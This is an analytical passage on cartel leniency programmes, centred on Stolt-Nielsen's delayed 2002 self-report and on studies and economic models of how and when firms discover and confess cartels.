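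Virgin's lawyers appear to have missed a second set of contacts in 2006, or to have looked only at fuel surcharges and British Airways. Alternatively, they may have found the contacts and judged them legal. The OFT sent both airlines its formal allegations in 2010 but closed the case on 14 December 2012, having found no grounds for action.

It is hard to fault Virgin's internal review for missing the Hong Kong contacts, since the OFT never established that they amounted to a cartel. The outcome also gives some support to Montgomery's remark about the race. A company that waits until it is sure it has broken the law may lose immunity to a rival, so some companies will report conduct that turns out not to justify a penalty. Cathay's report led to a case that occupied the OFT and both airlines for about five years.

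## Stolt-Nielsen, 2002: the general counsel knew and the company waited

The general counsel of Stolt-Nielsen, a shipping company, found written evidence of a cartel in January 2002. The company first contacted the Justice Department about ten months later, in late November, when a newspaper was already reporting his allegations. By comparison, Amcor reported its cartel three days after its lawyers saw the evidence.

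Stolt-Nielsen operated parcel tankers, ships with separate tanks that can carry several customers' chemicals on one voyage. According to the federal judge Kauffman (2007), in *United States v. Stolt-Nielsen S.A*, its cartel began in August 1998, when two of its executives, Samuel Cooperman and Andrew Pickering, met executives of the Norwegian firm Odfjell in London. They agreed not to compete for each other's customers on deep-sea routes, then exchanged customer lists. In *Government's Amended Proposed Findings of Fact*, the prosecutors Hill, Norman and colleagues (2007) counted almost 150 customers on the lists. Stolt-Nielsen also had a looser arrangement with a Dutch rival, Jo Tankers.

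### The memo on the desk

Paul O'Brien had worked at Stolt-Nielsen since 1991 and, as general counsel, was responsible for its compliance with antitrust law. In January 2002 someone anonymously left a copy of an internal memo on his desk. Bjorn Jansen, a business director, had written it in April 2001 for his superior, Richard Wingfield, who had taken over the cartel from Pickering. In it, Jansen weighed the merits of competing with Odfjell and concluded that "continued coop is preferable".

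According to the prosecutors, O'Brien knew the company's abbreviations and all its written agreements with competitors, so he could tell that "coop" in the memo did not refer to a lawful contract. John Nannes, the outside lawyer who later handled the leniency application, couldn't tell from the memo alone whether the firms were colluding or had each decided independently not to pursue the other's customers. His doubt doesn't change the date of discovery, because the memo gave O'Brien a concrete reason to suspect collusion.

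In early February O'Brien sent Cooperman, by then chairman of the shipping subsidiary, a memorandum raising antitrust concerns. O'Brien then told him that Jansen's memo showed an express agreement with Odfjell to allocate customers. Cooperman was one of the men who had started the cartel, but O'Brien did not know this, according to Scott Hammond, a senior Justice Department official, in a 2008 interview (Vascott, *Scott Hammond on Stolt-Nielsen*).

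Accounts of Cooperman's response conflict. Kauffman found that Cooperman met each business director and ordered all collusion to stop immediately. The prosecutors said that he called Jansen "stupid" for writing the memo and lectured the directors on why it made sense for the two firms to avoid each other's customers. Cooperman also wrote a report of an internal investigation, in which he claimed to have interviewed Jansen and two other directors. All three testified that he had never asked them whether they were colluding.

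O'Brien resigned on 1 March. In his lawsuit, he said the company had refused to stop its crimes or commission an independent investigation. He could not lawfully give legal advice that furthered those crimes, and he feared criminal liability if he stayed in management. Cooperman told him the company expected him to keep its information confidential.

### Ten months

The dates below come from Kauffman and, for the February memorandum, the amended complaint and the newspaper's call, from Hill and colleagues.

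| Date in 2002 | Event | Days before the first call |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-January | O'Brien finds Jansen's memo | about 310 |
| Early February | O'Brien writes to Cooperman | about 290 |
| 1 March | O'Brien resigns | 266 |
| 11 March | Stolt-Nielsen issues a revised antitrust handbook | 256 |
| 26 March | Wingfield tells Odfjell and Jo Tankers about the new policy | 241 |
| 24 April | An outside lawyer trains managers in Connecticut | 212 |
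| 18 June | O'Brien sues the company and Cooperman | 157 |
| 14 August | Cooperman reports to the parent company's board | 100 |
| 1 November | O'Brien files an amended complaint | 21 |
| About 21 November | The Wall Street Journal contacts the company | 1 |
| 22 November | The newspaper publishes its article, and Nannes calls the Justice Department | 0 |

Kauffman says only that O'Brien made his discovery in January. He dates the first telephone calls with the department to 24 November, while the prosecutors date them to 22 November. The reporting delay was therefore between 295 and 327 days.

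During that time, Stolt-Nielsen issued the handbook and held compulsory seminars in Connecticut, Houston, Rotterdam and Singapore. By the end of July, 134 employees had certified that they would obey the policy and knew of no current violations. Wingfield returned two mobile phones that Odfjell had suggested the firms use for collusion. Managers also told employees to hand in or discard their customer lists. This was a sensible way to end the cartel, but an odd instruction if the company meant to report it, because the discarded lists could have been evidence.

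The independent directors heard of the allegations only because someone anonymously sent one of them, Richard Fisher, a copy of O'Brien's lawsuit. He asked for the matter to go before the board. On 14 August Cooperman told the directors that no antitrust violations were taking place. According to the prosecutors, he also called the accusations baseless and the lawsuit blackmail. Kauffman did not think he had misled the board, because his report concerned ongoing conduct. But leniency also covers past conduct, and directors who heard only about ongoing conduct could not know that the company had something to confess.

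By November, the company could no longer expect the cartel to stay secret. O'Brien's amended complaint publicly accused it of breaking American antitrust law, and a lawyer seeking clients for a damages claim had shown pages from Wingfield's journal to one of its customers. Cooperman hired Nannes, a former senior antitrust official, in the middle of the month, perhaps before the newspaper called. Nannes first met him on the day the article appeared. The Justice Department had also read the article and opened an investigation. The company very probably would not have called the department that week without the publicity.

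The other two cartel members could have confessed first. In March, Wingfield told them that Stolt-Nielsen's lawyer had raised antitrust concerns, and he emailed them the new handbook at their request. That month Odfjell also paid $50,000 to an employee, Trond Storli, who had obtained the combined customer list and threatened to expose the cartel. Odfjell required him to certify that he knew of no violation. Both firms thus had clear warnings that the cartel might be exposed, but neither went to the authorities for another eight months.

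### What the leniency agreement required

The Justice Department gave Stolt-Nielsen a provisional marker on 4 December and confirmed it on 17 December. Nannes began a proper investigation only then. Wingfield gave him journals and partial customer lists and, with Pickering's help, found the combined list behind a piece of furniture in his office. On 8 January 2003, 22 days after the marker was confirmed, Nannes described the cartel to the department in detail. An independent investigation in February 2002 might have been just as quick.

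The parties signed a conditional leniency agreement on 15 January. On 8 April the department suspended the company's duty to cooperate, after Hugo Finlay of Jo Tankers said that the collusion had continued past March 2002. It formally revoked leniency on 2 March 2004. Stolt-Nielsen won an injunction against the revocation in 2005, but an appeals court overturned it because judges could not stop prosecutors from bringing charges, so the company would have to use the agreement as a defence.

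A grand jury indicted the company, Cooperman and Wingfield on 6 September 2006. Stolt-Nielsen said the indictment broke a written promise and could discourage other companies from reporting themselves, according to MarineLink. Lawyers later said in a survey that the case had changed their advice.

The dispute centred on Stolt-Nielsen's statement in the agreement that, on discovering the cartel, it had taken "prompt and effective action to terminate its part". The department considered the agreement conditional on this statement. O'Brien had discovered the cartel in early 2002, so if Wingfield and Jansen colluded until November, the statement was false. In the department's view, the agreement would then be void and protect neither the company nor its executives.

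The company pointed to the only date in the agreement, 15 January 2003. The department had promised not to prosecute it for any act connected with the cartel before that date. The agreement did not mention March 2002 or define "discovery" or "prompt". Nannes had never told the department when the collusion ended, and nobody had asked him. Cooperman and Wingfield had personally promised only to cooperate in future.

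Kauffman dismissed the indictment on 29 November 2007 in *United States of America v. Stolt-Nielsen S.A., et al* (Kauffman, 2007). He agreed with the department that, under its 1998 policy, discovery occurred when the board or the company's lawyers were first informed. Willkie's *Federal Court Again Rejects Justice Department* (2008) explains that O'Brien's discovery therefore triggered the duty to act. But Kauffman held that "prompt" meant starting quickly and working diligently, not ending all collusion at once, and that any ambiguity counted against the department because it had drafted the agreement.

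This reading alone would probably not have won the company its case, because Kauffman also held that "effective" action had to produce its intended effect. Eight more months of collusion would have been difficult to excuse under that standard. The company won mainly because he found no credible evidence that the collusion had continued.

### Had the collusion stopped?

A customer allocation leaves little evidence of when it ends. Unlike price-fixers who phone each other before every increase, firms that share out customers mostly just refrain from bidding, which they can keep doing without further contact. Wingfield told Odfjell in March that the new policy did not require Stolt-Nielsen to pursue all of Odfjell's customers. Kauffman accepted this as a lawful explanation, partly because Stolt-Nielsen lacked the ships to pursue them all. The prosecutors saw it as an assurance that the cartel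 would continue.

Kauffman considered new competition strong evidence that the cartel had ended. Between March and November, each firm won contracts that the cartel had reserved for the other. Stolt-Nielsen also bid aggressively for the business of Sasol, a South African company allocated to Odfjell, and Wingfield refused Odfjell's demands to withdraw. An Odfjell executive testified that Wingfield then leaked the bid, which let Odfjell keep the contract by cutting its price by 2 to 3 per cent. But Kauffman found that Odfjell had cut its price by more than 7 per cent, after Sasol gave it a last chance to improve its offer.

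He also distrusted the witnesses. Those from Odfjell and Jo Tankers testified under agreements that offered them or their employers better treatment, and they had reason to resent Stolt-Nielsen for reporting them. Jansen first said the cartel ended in March 2002, then changed his account after the department threatened his immunity. Hendrikus van Westenbrugge of Jo Tankers had gone to prison because of Stolt-Nielsen's evidence, but he denied one of the bargains the prosecutors alleged.

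The prosecutors had better evidence than Judge Kauffman's findings suggest. On 17 June 2002 Wingfield wrote "58/62" in his journal beside a note about price guidance for a customer called SK. The next day an Odfjell executive emailed the same two numbers to a subordinate and told him to bid higher. Stolt-Nielsen replied that similar prices appeared in an Odfjell memo about another route. Kauffman's findings do not mention the matching numbers. A Stolt-Nielsen manager also testified that he heard Wingfield repeat freight rates to Odfjell on the phone during the Sasol bidding. Kauffman mentions that call but not the rates.

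The prosecutors noted that cartel members had occasionally cheated before March too, so competition for a few contracts did not prove that the agreement was over. Some collusion may therefore have survived the new policy, though Judge Kauffman heard the witnesses in person and the prosecutors had the burden of proof.

Kauffman also based the dismissal on fairness. The department had used Stolt-Nielsen's evidence to obtain $62 million in fines from the other two firms and prison terms for three executives. When it signed the agreement, it already knew that the company had neither investigated independently nor reported in early 2002. It then suspended the agreement without speaking to Wingfield or Cooperman.

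Hammond said that the department did not appeal because a higher court was unlikely to overturn findings about witnesses' credibility. He criticised Stolt-Nielsen for letting a founder of the cartel investigate it, and for sending Wingfield to end the conspiracy at private meetings without a lawyer or a record. These criticisms hold even if the company's own account is accepted. An outside lawyer at the March meetings could have settled much of the later argument about what Wingfield said.

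A company that stops colluding but waits to report must later prove what its managers did in the meantime. If Stolt-Nielsen had reported in February 2002, there would have been no eight-month period to dispute. Hammond advised companies to seek a marker as soon as they have any reason to suspect a cartel. Since 2022 the department has also required prompt reporting, so a company that waited ten months could now lose leniency even if it had stopped colluding at once.

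### What O'Brien could do

American lawyers must keep client information confidential even when no court has called them to testify. The Connecticut court's 2003 ruling in O'Brien's lawsuit, *Paul E. O'Brien v. Stolt-Nielsen Transportation Group Ltd., et al* (FindLaw), shows how uncertain the exceptions were. Connecticut allowed but did not require lawyers to reveal a client's crime if it was likely to cause others substantial financial harm. A cartel would seem to qualify, but O'Brien worked in Connecticut and reportedly belonged to the New York and Louisiana bars, so it was unclear which state's rules applied to him.

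O'Brien alleged that the company had threatened him with a lawsuit or professional sanctions if he went to the authorities. He asked the court to declare that he could go to them, but it declined because he had not said he intended to report anything. In December 2002 the Justice Department asked Stolt-Nielsen to waive its legal privilege so that officials could interview him. The company refused while it was seeking leniency for the cartel he had found.

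O'Brien had more freedom inside the company. Connecticut's rules suggested that a lawyer who learned of serious wrongdoing ask management to reconsider, recommend an outside legal opinion, or take the matter to the company's highest authority. O'Brien's report led to the new compliance policy and, if Kauffman was right, ended the collusion. It did not lead to a confession, because he made it to Cooperman. The company later argued that O'Brien should have gone to the board before resigning. The court replied that the rules did not strictly require this. Going to the board was still probably the most valuable step left to him for securing leniency. Fisher asked questions as soon as he saw the lawsuit.

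A lawyer whose superiors do nothing can resign, but people outside the company won't learn why from the resignation alone. O'Brien also sued for constructive discharge, claiming that the company had made it impossible for him to stay. State courts disagreed about whether in-house lawyers could bring such claims. In 1991 the Illinois Supreme Court rejected one from a lawyer whose employer fired him after he objected to the sale of unsafe dialysis machines, reasoning that lawyers' professional duties already protected the public. The Connecticut court thought a right to sue would make in-house lawyers less likely to stay silent, and let O'Brien's main claims proceed.

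The government learned of the cartel from a newspaper report on the general counsel's lawsuit. He had not reported it to any authority himself. Suing was slow and expensive, and it left open how much confidential information he could use to prove his case.

### What the law has changed

The American Bar Association, whose model rules most states adapt, strengthened the duty to report internally in August 2003. A lawyer who knows of a violation likely to harm the company substantially must now normally report it to higher authority in the company, including the board if necessary. If the board fails to address a clear violation, the lawyer may disclose it outside the company, but only to prevent substantial harm to the company. A lawyer who resigns over such a report must make sure the board learns of the resignation. Had this rule been in force when O'Brien left in March 2002, his departure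 should have brought the matter to the directors. States can depart from the model, and California does not allow the outside disclosure.

In the same month, the Securities and Exchange Commission began requiring lawyers who represent listed companies before it to report evidence of securities violations, breaches of fiduciary duty and "similar" offences internally, up to the independent directors if necessary. The requirement does not clearly cover cartels.

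Protection from retaliation came much later. Connecticut already had a whistleblower statute, but according to Hinckley Allen's *A Connecticut Superior Court Expands the Tort of Wrongful Discharge*, it protected employees who reported to a government agency, not those who complained only inside the company. It would not have protected O'Brien for his memorandum to Cooperman, or the person who left Jansen's memo on his desk.

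The Criminal Antitrust Anti-Retaliation Act, which became federal law in December 2020, also covers internal reports. An employer may not dismiss, demote, threaten or harass an employee, contractor or agent for reporting a suspected criminal antitrust offence to the federal government, a supervisor or a colleague responsible for investigating misconduct. Victims of retaliation have 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, and can go to federal court if the department has not decided within 180 days of the complaint. They can get their jobs back, with lost pay, interest and compensation for other losses, including legal costs.

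The Act would probably have protected O'Brien's report, but he would still have had to show that the company forced him out. It does not protect anyone who planned and initiated the cartel. That would probably exclude Pickering, who attended the founding meeting and knew as much about the cartel as anyone. The Act also does not cover reports of purely civil antitrust violations, and it offers no reward.

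The Act also leaves lawyers' duty of confidentiality unchanged. An employer that retaliates against its general counsel for reporting a cartel to the government may break the law, but the lawyer could still face disciplinary proceedings for disclosing the information. The Act does not require a company to act on an internal report either. Cooperman could have kept O'Brien in his job and treated him well without contacting the Justice Department.

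## Who finds the cartel: the cases compared with the statistics

At Stolt-Nielsen, as at most of the other firms, a lawyer was the first to discover the cartel. The table shows how each of the six firms that obtained leniency found out.

| Firm | Trigger | First to discover the cartel | Evidence | Who decided to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amcor | Lawsuit against former executives | Outside lawyers | Secret recordings | The board, on its lawyers' advice |
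| Christie's | Chief executive's departure | Outside lawyers | File of about 460 pages | New management, by the company's account |
| Chicken of the Sea | Probably the merger review | Unclear | Probably emails and other internal documents | Unclear |
| Lufthansa | Employees' reports | Compliance officers, then in-house lawyers | Employees' accounts | Unclear |
| Virgin Atlantic | Probably the air cargo raids | The company's lawyers | Unclear | Unclear |
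| Stolt-Nielsen | Memo left anonymously on a desk | General counsel | The memo | Apparently Samuel Cooperman, who had helped start the cartel |

Lawyers or compliance officers discovered the cartel at five of the six firms. This is partly because the definition of discovery above excludes most of the staff who might notice a cartel first, including the Lufthansa employees who went to the compliance officers.

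Few of these lawyers were looking for a cartel. Those at Amcor, Christie's and Stolt-Nielsen received evidence they had not sought. Virgin's lawyers may be an exception, if the cargo raids prompted them to search. None of the six firms appears to have found its cartel through a routine audit.

At Amcor and Christie's, the evidence came from cartel participants who had left or were leaving the firm. We can infer little about other firms from two cases out of six. Even if the six were a random sample, which they are not, the true share of such cases could be anywhere from about 4 to 78 per cent.

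At four of the firms, someone at or near the top already knew about the cartel: Jones at Amcor, Davidge at Christie's, Ridgway at Virgin and Cooperman at Stolt-Nielsen's shipping subsidiary. Lawyers were valuable mainly because they could bypass the boss, which Amcor's lawyers did but O'Brien did not.

### 132 European cartels

*Who Blows the Whistle on Cartels?* (Jiménez, Ojeda-Cabral and Ordóñez-de-Haro, 2023) studies 132 cartels that the European Commission punished between 1996 and 2020. It combines their 1,568 member companies into 683 groups, because a parent usually applies for leniency on behalf of all its subsidiaries, and estimates which characteristics made a group more likely to apply first.

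Leniency applications started 74 per cent of the investigations. The share rose from 53 per cent under the Commission's 1996 leniency programme to 68 per cent under the 2002 programme and 98 per cent (51 of 52 cartels) under the 2006 programme.

These figures show how the Commission learned of a cartel, not how the firm learned of it. A firm that confesses to the Commission because American prosecutors are already investigating, as Christie's did, is counted the same way as one whose employees went to a compliance officer. The 98 per cent figure is therefore not evidence that firms usually find cartels by checking their own conduct.

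The Commission had described about 40 of the 683 groups as leaders or instigators. These ringleaders were less likely than other groups to apply for leniency first, but more likely to apply once someone else had. A larger expected fine made most groups more likely to apply first, but it made ringleaders less likely to do so.

The rules may explain much of this. About 31 of the 40 ringleaders fell under the 1996 programme, which did not offer ringleaders full immunity. The Commission opened it to them in 2002, provided they had not coerced others. Only about two fell under the 2006 programme, too few to show whether ringleaders are still reluctant to apply. The ringleader label is also unreliable, as Jiménez and colleagues acknowledge, because the Commission applies it only when it has enough evidence. Much of that evidence comes from the first firm to confess, which has little reason to describe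 itself as the leader.

By contrast, a study of American data on 799 cartels between 1984 and 2009 found that the leader seemed more likely to report and receive immunity, according to a summary from FREE Policy Briefs. This is surprising because the Justice Department's guidelines exclude leaders from immunity. The study used a broader definition of a leader, which included firms known for disciplining or bullying the other members.

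The best predictor of a first confession in the European data was the share of the cartel's companies that belonged to one group. A group that owned six of a cartel's ten companies was more likely to confess first than a group that owned one. The researchers attribute this to the larger losses such a group expects from the fines. But six subsidiaries also have more employees who might talk than one does, and more managers who might leave on bad terms, so headquarters has more chances to hear about the cartel. The data cannot separate the two explanations.

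Leniency applications were less likely to expose bid-rigging cartels, which made up 12 per cent of the sample. One possible reason is that rigged tenders can also involve bribery. A firm that confesses to the cartel may then face a corruption charge that leniency does not cover.

### Large firms and listed firms

Earlier studies suggest that large firms are more likely to confess. Brenner's 2011 study of 39 European cartel cases, as Jiménez and colleagues summarise it, found that large multinationals were more likely to reveal a cartel, which Brenner attributed to their greater legal resources. Rosenboom's 2020 study of 366 members of 63 Dutch cartels found that members were more likely to apply for leniency if they faced a higher basic fine or belonged to a listed company.

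*Determinants of self-reporting under the European corporate leniency program* (Hoang, Hüschelrath and colleagues, 2014) uses data on 442 groups in 76 cartel cases that the European Commission decided between 2000 and 2011. A group was more likely to become the chief witness if it was a repeat offender, expected a larger fine, operated in more countries or had a larger share of the cartelised market.

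Large and listed companies have more lawyers, compliance officers and outside directors, so they may discover more of their cartels. They also have more to lose from a fine, so they could confess more often even if they discovered cartels no more often than small firms. None of these studies measures discovery directly.

The findings conflict on whether larger groups are more likely to confess. Hoang and colleagues found that a group with more companies was slightly less likely to confess, while Jiménez and colleagues found the opposite. The results may differ because Hoang and colleagues counted a group's companies, whereas Jiménez and colleagues calculated their share of the cartel's membership. A group with six companies in a cartel of 30 is large by the first measure and fairly small by the second.

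Both studies found that repeat offenders were more likely to confess first under the 2002 programme, but Jiménez and colleagues found no clear effect under the other two programmes. A firm that has been through one cartel case may search its files more thoroughly afterwards, or it may just know how leniency works.

### Independent directors

*Whistleblowers on the Board?* (Campello, Ferrés and Ormazabal, 2017) covers 191 listed American firms that authorities around the world prosecuted over 199 cartels between 2002 and 2012. The firms faced 579 prosecutions, counting each jurisdiction separately, and had applied for leniency in 53 of them, or about 9 per cent.

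Firms with more independent directors were more likely to apply for leniency. Adding one or two independent directors to an average board raised the probability by about 2.2 percentage points, roughly a quarter of the 9 per cent average. The estimate controls for the firms' size, finances and governance, and for differences between the cartels. Firms with more independent directors were also more likely to replace their chief executive after news of a prosecution.

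Campello and colleagues explain this by the directors' own interests. Independent directors gain little from a cartel's profits, but they often sit on several boards and can lose those seats if one company is caught. In the year after a prosecution, directors of cartel firms left 11.3 per cent of their seats at companies not involved in the cartel, compared with an average departure rate of 7.9 per cent in a large database of directors.

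It is less clear that independent directors discover cartels. The researchers' main example is Tecumseh Products, which made compressors for refrigerators. In 2009 an internal investigation directed by its board found that managers had fixed prices, and the company applied for leniency in the United States, the European Union and Brazil. It is unclear why the board started the investigation.

The same economists' 2017 summary, *Whistleblowers on the board*, also cites Crompton, whose independent directors ordered a thorough search for antitrust violations. Crompton received a large reduction in its fine for fixing the price of rubber chemicals, which is a sign that it cooperated well. But it didn't get full immunity, so its board was probably responding to an investigation somebody else had started.

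The share of independent directors did not predict which firms the authorities would prosecute. The more likely explanation is that independent directors have little influence until they hear about the cartel, as at Stolt-Nielsen, but they could also be preventing some cartels and exposing others, with the two effects cancelling out. The 2017 summary reports that cartels ended sooner if their members had more independent directors, but this comes from a simple comparison of firms above and below the median.

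The 2.2-point estimate is also rough. It comes from a 2015 version of the paper, which put the share-price benefit of independent directors on the day of an announcement at nearly one percentage point. The 2017 summary puts it at nearly half a percentage point.

### When a firm would rather not look

A firm that could find its cartel may decide not to. *Corporate criminals in a market context* (Auriol, Hjelmeng and Søreide, 2023), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, models this decision. In the model, employees may commit a crime that raises the firm's profits without management knowing.

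The firm can invest in preventive measures, such as clearance procedures and whistleblowing channels, and can spend an amount m on day-to-day monitoring. More monitoring raises the probability f(m) that the firm detects a crime, though each extra euro helps less than the last. A firm that does no monitoring finds nothing. The authority may also detect the crime, with probability g, but for the same effort it is less likely to do so than the firm because it is an outsider. If the authority catches the firm, the firm pays a fine F. A firm that reports itself pays a lower fine, R, which is zero under full immunity.

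A firm that has found the crime will report it if R is lower than the fine it can expect for hiding it. With full immunity, any real risk of detection is enough to make it report.

The firm must also decide beforehand how much to look. If it doesn't find the crime, it expects to pay g × F. If it does, it reports and pays R. Finding the crime is therefore worth gF − R, and the firm increases its monitoring until

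f′(m) × (gF − R) = c′(m),

where c(m) is the cost of monitoring. At that point, the last euro spent on monitoring saves exactly one euro in expected fines. If gF is no greater than R, the firm does no monitoring at all.

For example, suppose the fine is €10 million, a firm that reports gets full immunity, and the authority has a 20 per cent chance of finding the cartel. The expected fine is €2 million. An audit with a 50 per cent chance of finding the cartel saves the firm €1 million on average, so it is worth doing if it costs €500,000. If the authority's chance falls to 4 per cent, the same audit saves only €200,000, which is less than it costs, so the firm won't do it.

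Auriol and colleagues conclude that leniency cannot replace an authority's own investigations, because firms have no reason to look for a cartel that nobody else is likely to find. The 98 per cent figure therefore looks less like a success. If the Commission finds almost no cartels without a leniency application, firms may monitor less, and applications will eventually fall. The researchers cite OECD figures showing that leniency applications worldwide fell from nearly 600 in 2015 to fewer than 200 in 2021. The decline fits their prediction but could have other causes, including the pandemic towards the end of the period.

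The model omits the chance that another cartel member will confess, which may worry a firm more than the authority does. But that member must first discover the cartel too, so if every member avoids looking, none will confess.

Leniency also weakens deterrence in the model. In the example, a firm that never audits expects a fine of €2 million, which deters it from joining a cartel that would earn it €1.5 million. With immunity and the audit, the expected fine falls to €1 million, so the cartel becomes profitable if the audit costs less than €500,000. Auriol and colleagues therefore recommend leniency only if the authority detects too few cartels to deter them outright. In that case, they recommend full immunity for firms that report and the maximum fine for those that don't.

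In the model, a firm that reports keeps all its profits from the cartel and pays no damages to customers. A more realistic example can add €3 million in damages and lost future profits whenever the cartel comes to light. If the firm doesn't look, it has a 20 per cent chance of losing €13 million, an expected cost of €2.6 million. If it looks, finds the cartel and reports it, it loses €3 million for certain, so even a free audit would be a bad investment. With these figures, the authority's chance of detecting the cartel would have to exceed about 23 per cent before the firm had any reason to look.

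A heavier penalty for firms that knew about a cartel and hid it can discourage firms from looking for one. Suppose such a firm would be fined €14 million instead of €10 million. Hiding the cartel would then cost it €3.4 million on average, and reporting would still cost €3 million. Both amounts are more than the €2.6 million it expects to lose by staying ignorant. Auriol and colleagues also see no benefit in a heavier fine for concealment, but for a different reason. In their model, immunity already gives a firm that finds a crime enough reason to report it.

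Parts of the model fit the six cases badly. A firm that avoids an audit can still learn about its cartel, as Amcor did. It can then choose only whether to investigate further and whether to report.

The model also treats management as innocent, which it was not at four of the six firms. A chief executive who took part in the cartel cares about his own job and liberty as well as the company's fine. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Self-Reporting Schemes Deter Corporate Crime?* describes a model that separates the manager's interests from the company's. A manager privately decides whether to commit a crime, and the board then decides whether to investigate. If the board finds the crime and reports it, the company gets a lower penalty but the manager may be prosecuted. This model fits Amcor better than Stolt-Nielsen, where Cooperman ran the investigation himself.

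### What the evidence leaves out

Researchers can study only cartels that somebody exposed, and this may exaggerate the role of lawyers. Suppose that 100 firms each discover a cartel, half through a lawyer and half through a sales director who took no part in it. Forty of the lawyers persuade their firms to report, but only five of the sales directors do, and the other 45 sales directors say nothing. If nobody exposes the remaining cartels, lawyers will appear to have made 40 of 45 discoveries, or 89 per cent, when they made half.

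The statistical studies have the same problem. Jiménez and colleagues can show which members of a punished cartel were likely to confess first, but not how many firms found a cartel and kept it secret. A cartel whose ringleader keeps everyone loyal may never appear in the data.

Even for exposed cartels, the record usually doesn't show what triggered the discovery. The Commission must prove what the cartel did but, as Mueller's case showed, doesn't need to explain how the applicant's lawyers heard about it. Counting triggers across all 132 European cartels would probably require asking the people involved.

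For a 2012 study, Sokol surveyed 234 American antitrust lawyers and interviewed 51 specialists. Lawyers may hear things that never appear in a published decision, but they too see a selected group of companies, since one that decides not to investigate may never call them. An employee may also mislead them. He may have known for years that the calls to competitors were illegal and spoken up only because a colleague was about to, but claim that he has just realised it.

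The six cases are an even narrower selection, because they are unusually well documented, mostly thanks to later legal disputes such as Taubman's trial and the fight over Stolt-Nielsen's leniency. Such disputes are more likely when executives fall out with their employer or the company delays its report. There may be no public account of the discovery if an audit finds a cartel, the company reports it within a week, and every member settles. The absence of audits from the table is therefore only weak evidence that audits don't work.

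## How long firms take to confess, and why some never do

The reporting delay, from discovery to first contact with an authority, is known with reasonable confidence for only three of the six firms. It ranges from one day to almost eleven months.

| Firm | Discovery | First contact | Reporting delay | Age of the cartel at discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amcor | 19 November 2004 | 22 November 2004 | 3 days | Nearly 5 years |
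| Christie's | Around the end of 1999 | Apparently the next day | 1 day | More than 6 years |
| Chicken of the Sea | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Lufthansa | Between early 2004 and late 2005 | By 7 December 2005 | Between a few weeks and almost 2 years | 4 to 6 years |
| Virgin Atlantic | Unknown | 10 March 2006 | Up to 24 days if the cargo raids were the trigger, otherwise unknown | About 18 months, on the same assumption |
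| Stolt-Nielsen | January 2002 | 22 or 24 November 2002 | 295 to 327 days | About 3½ years |

Even the length of the known delays depends on who counts as having discovered the cartel. If Stephen Lash's memo of January 1995 counts as discovery, for example, Christie's took five years to confess.

The cartels went undiscovered for far longer than the firms then took to decide what to do, so faster confessions would have exposed them only a little earlier. Even at Stolt-Nielsen, which was slow to confess, the cartel had already run for about four times as long as the company then took to call the Justice Department.

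Only Christie's clearly met Freshfields' recommended 48-hour target. Amcor came close, since its evidence arrived on a Friday afternoon. After a dawn raid, the target is much shorter. Freshfields concedes that the decision whether to confess can be "very finely balanced". A company has to weigh the strength of its evidence, the likely fine, any criminal liability and the burden of continuous cooperation.

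Two days is a short time for all that, but an American marker commits a company to little. In the speech *A Matter of Trust*, Powers (2020), a senior official in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, explained that a lawyer needs only evidence of a possible offence to get a marker. Contacts with competitors are enough, even if it is unclear whether they led to an agreement. If the company finds there was no offence, it can withdraw the marker or let it expire.

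Powers also said that in a number of investigations a company had applied for leniency second, days or even hours after the first. The second company may face fines in the hundreds of millions of dollars and triple damages, and its executives may go to prison. In 2024 Manish Kumar, the division's top cartel enforcer, said applicants tended to "lose the race" to other cartel members (Vasant and Hirst, 2024, *US, EU cartel enforcers seeing uptick in immunity applications*).

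These officials want companies to hurry, so they have good reason to talk about close finishes. But the gap between two companies' calls doesn't show how long either one waited to report. A company that lost by three hours may have called on the day it discovered the cartel or may have known for two years. Close finishes are likely whenever one event, such as a subpoena, alarms several cartel members at once.

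### What the data measure instead

No dataset appears to measure the time from discovery to confession, because published decisions rarely include the date when a firm's board or lawyers learned of the cartel.

The closest substitute for the time between a firm discovering a cartel and confessing is the delay between the cartel's collapse and the leniency application. In *Delays in Leniency Application*, Gärtner and Zhou (2012) used European Commission decisions from a 16-year period and found that members often apply long after their cartel has ended. Some of these firms may have known about the cartel and waited, while in others perhaps nobody with the power to confess heard of it until years later.

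Stephan and Nikpay (2014), in *Leniency Theory and Complex Realities*, suggest that most leniency applications may concern cartels that have already stopped or are very likely to be caught. Their study of 40 international cartels found that 53 per cent had ended before any member applied and only 6 per cent ended afterwards, according to Jaspers (2019), in *Leniency in exchange for cartel confessions*. (Six per cent of 40 is not a whole number, so the percentages probably leave out a few cartels.)

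These figures weaken the claim that leniency breaks up active cartels. A firm whose cartel has already ended has less to lose by confessing because it has no cartel profits to give up. Its confession can still lead to fines for the other members and compensation for customers, but it comes too late to lower prices.

### When silence is cheaper

An invented example shows why a firm that has discovered its cartel might keep quiet. Suppose confessing brings immunity from the fine but costs the firm €20 million in damages to customers and €10 million in legal and other costs. If somebody else exposes the cartel, the firm pays the same €30 million plus a €110 million fine, for a total of €140 million. The board looks 36 months ahead.

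If the risk of exposure is p in each month, the chance of exposure within 36 months is 1 − (1 − p)³⁶. The expected cost of silence, in millions of euros, is therefore

140 × [1 − (1 − p)³⁶].

| Monthly risk of exposure | Chance of exposure within 36 months | Expected cost of silence | Certain cost of confessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 17% | about €23 million | €30 million |
| 1% | 30% | about €43 million | €30 million |
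| 5% | 84% | about €118 million | €30 million |

Silence is cheaper as long as the monthly risk stays below about 0.67 per cent.

A trigger can reverse a firm's decision to stay silent. Suppose the board puts the monthly risk of discovery at 0.5 per cent and decides not to confess. A sales manager who took part in the cartel then leaves after a quarrel and takes her files to a lawyer, which raises the risk to 5 per cent. Confessing would now cost the firm much less, on average, than staying silent, even if the higher risk lasted only five months.

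This may explain much of the difference between Amcor and Stolt-Nielsen. Amcor's lawyers learned of the cartel and the danger of exposure at the same time, while at Stolt-Nielsen the danger became acute only ten months after O'Brien found the memo.

The board can also wait and confess later. Suppose the monthly risk is 1 per cent, but the board expects some warning before exposure and thinks it would then have an even chance of still getting immunity. Exposure would cost €85 million on average, halfway between €30 million with immunity and €140 million without it. The expected cost of silence falls from €43 million to about €26 million, which makes waiting cheaper than confessing. A board that overestimates its chance of still getting immunity after a warning will wait too long.

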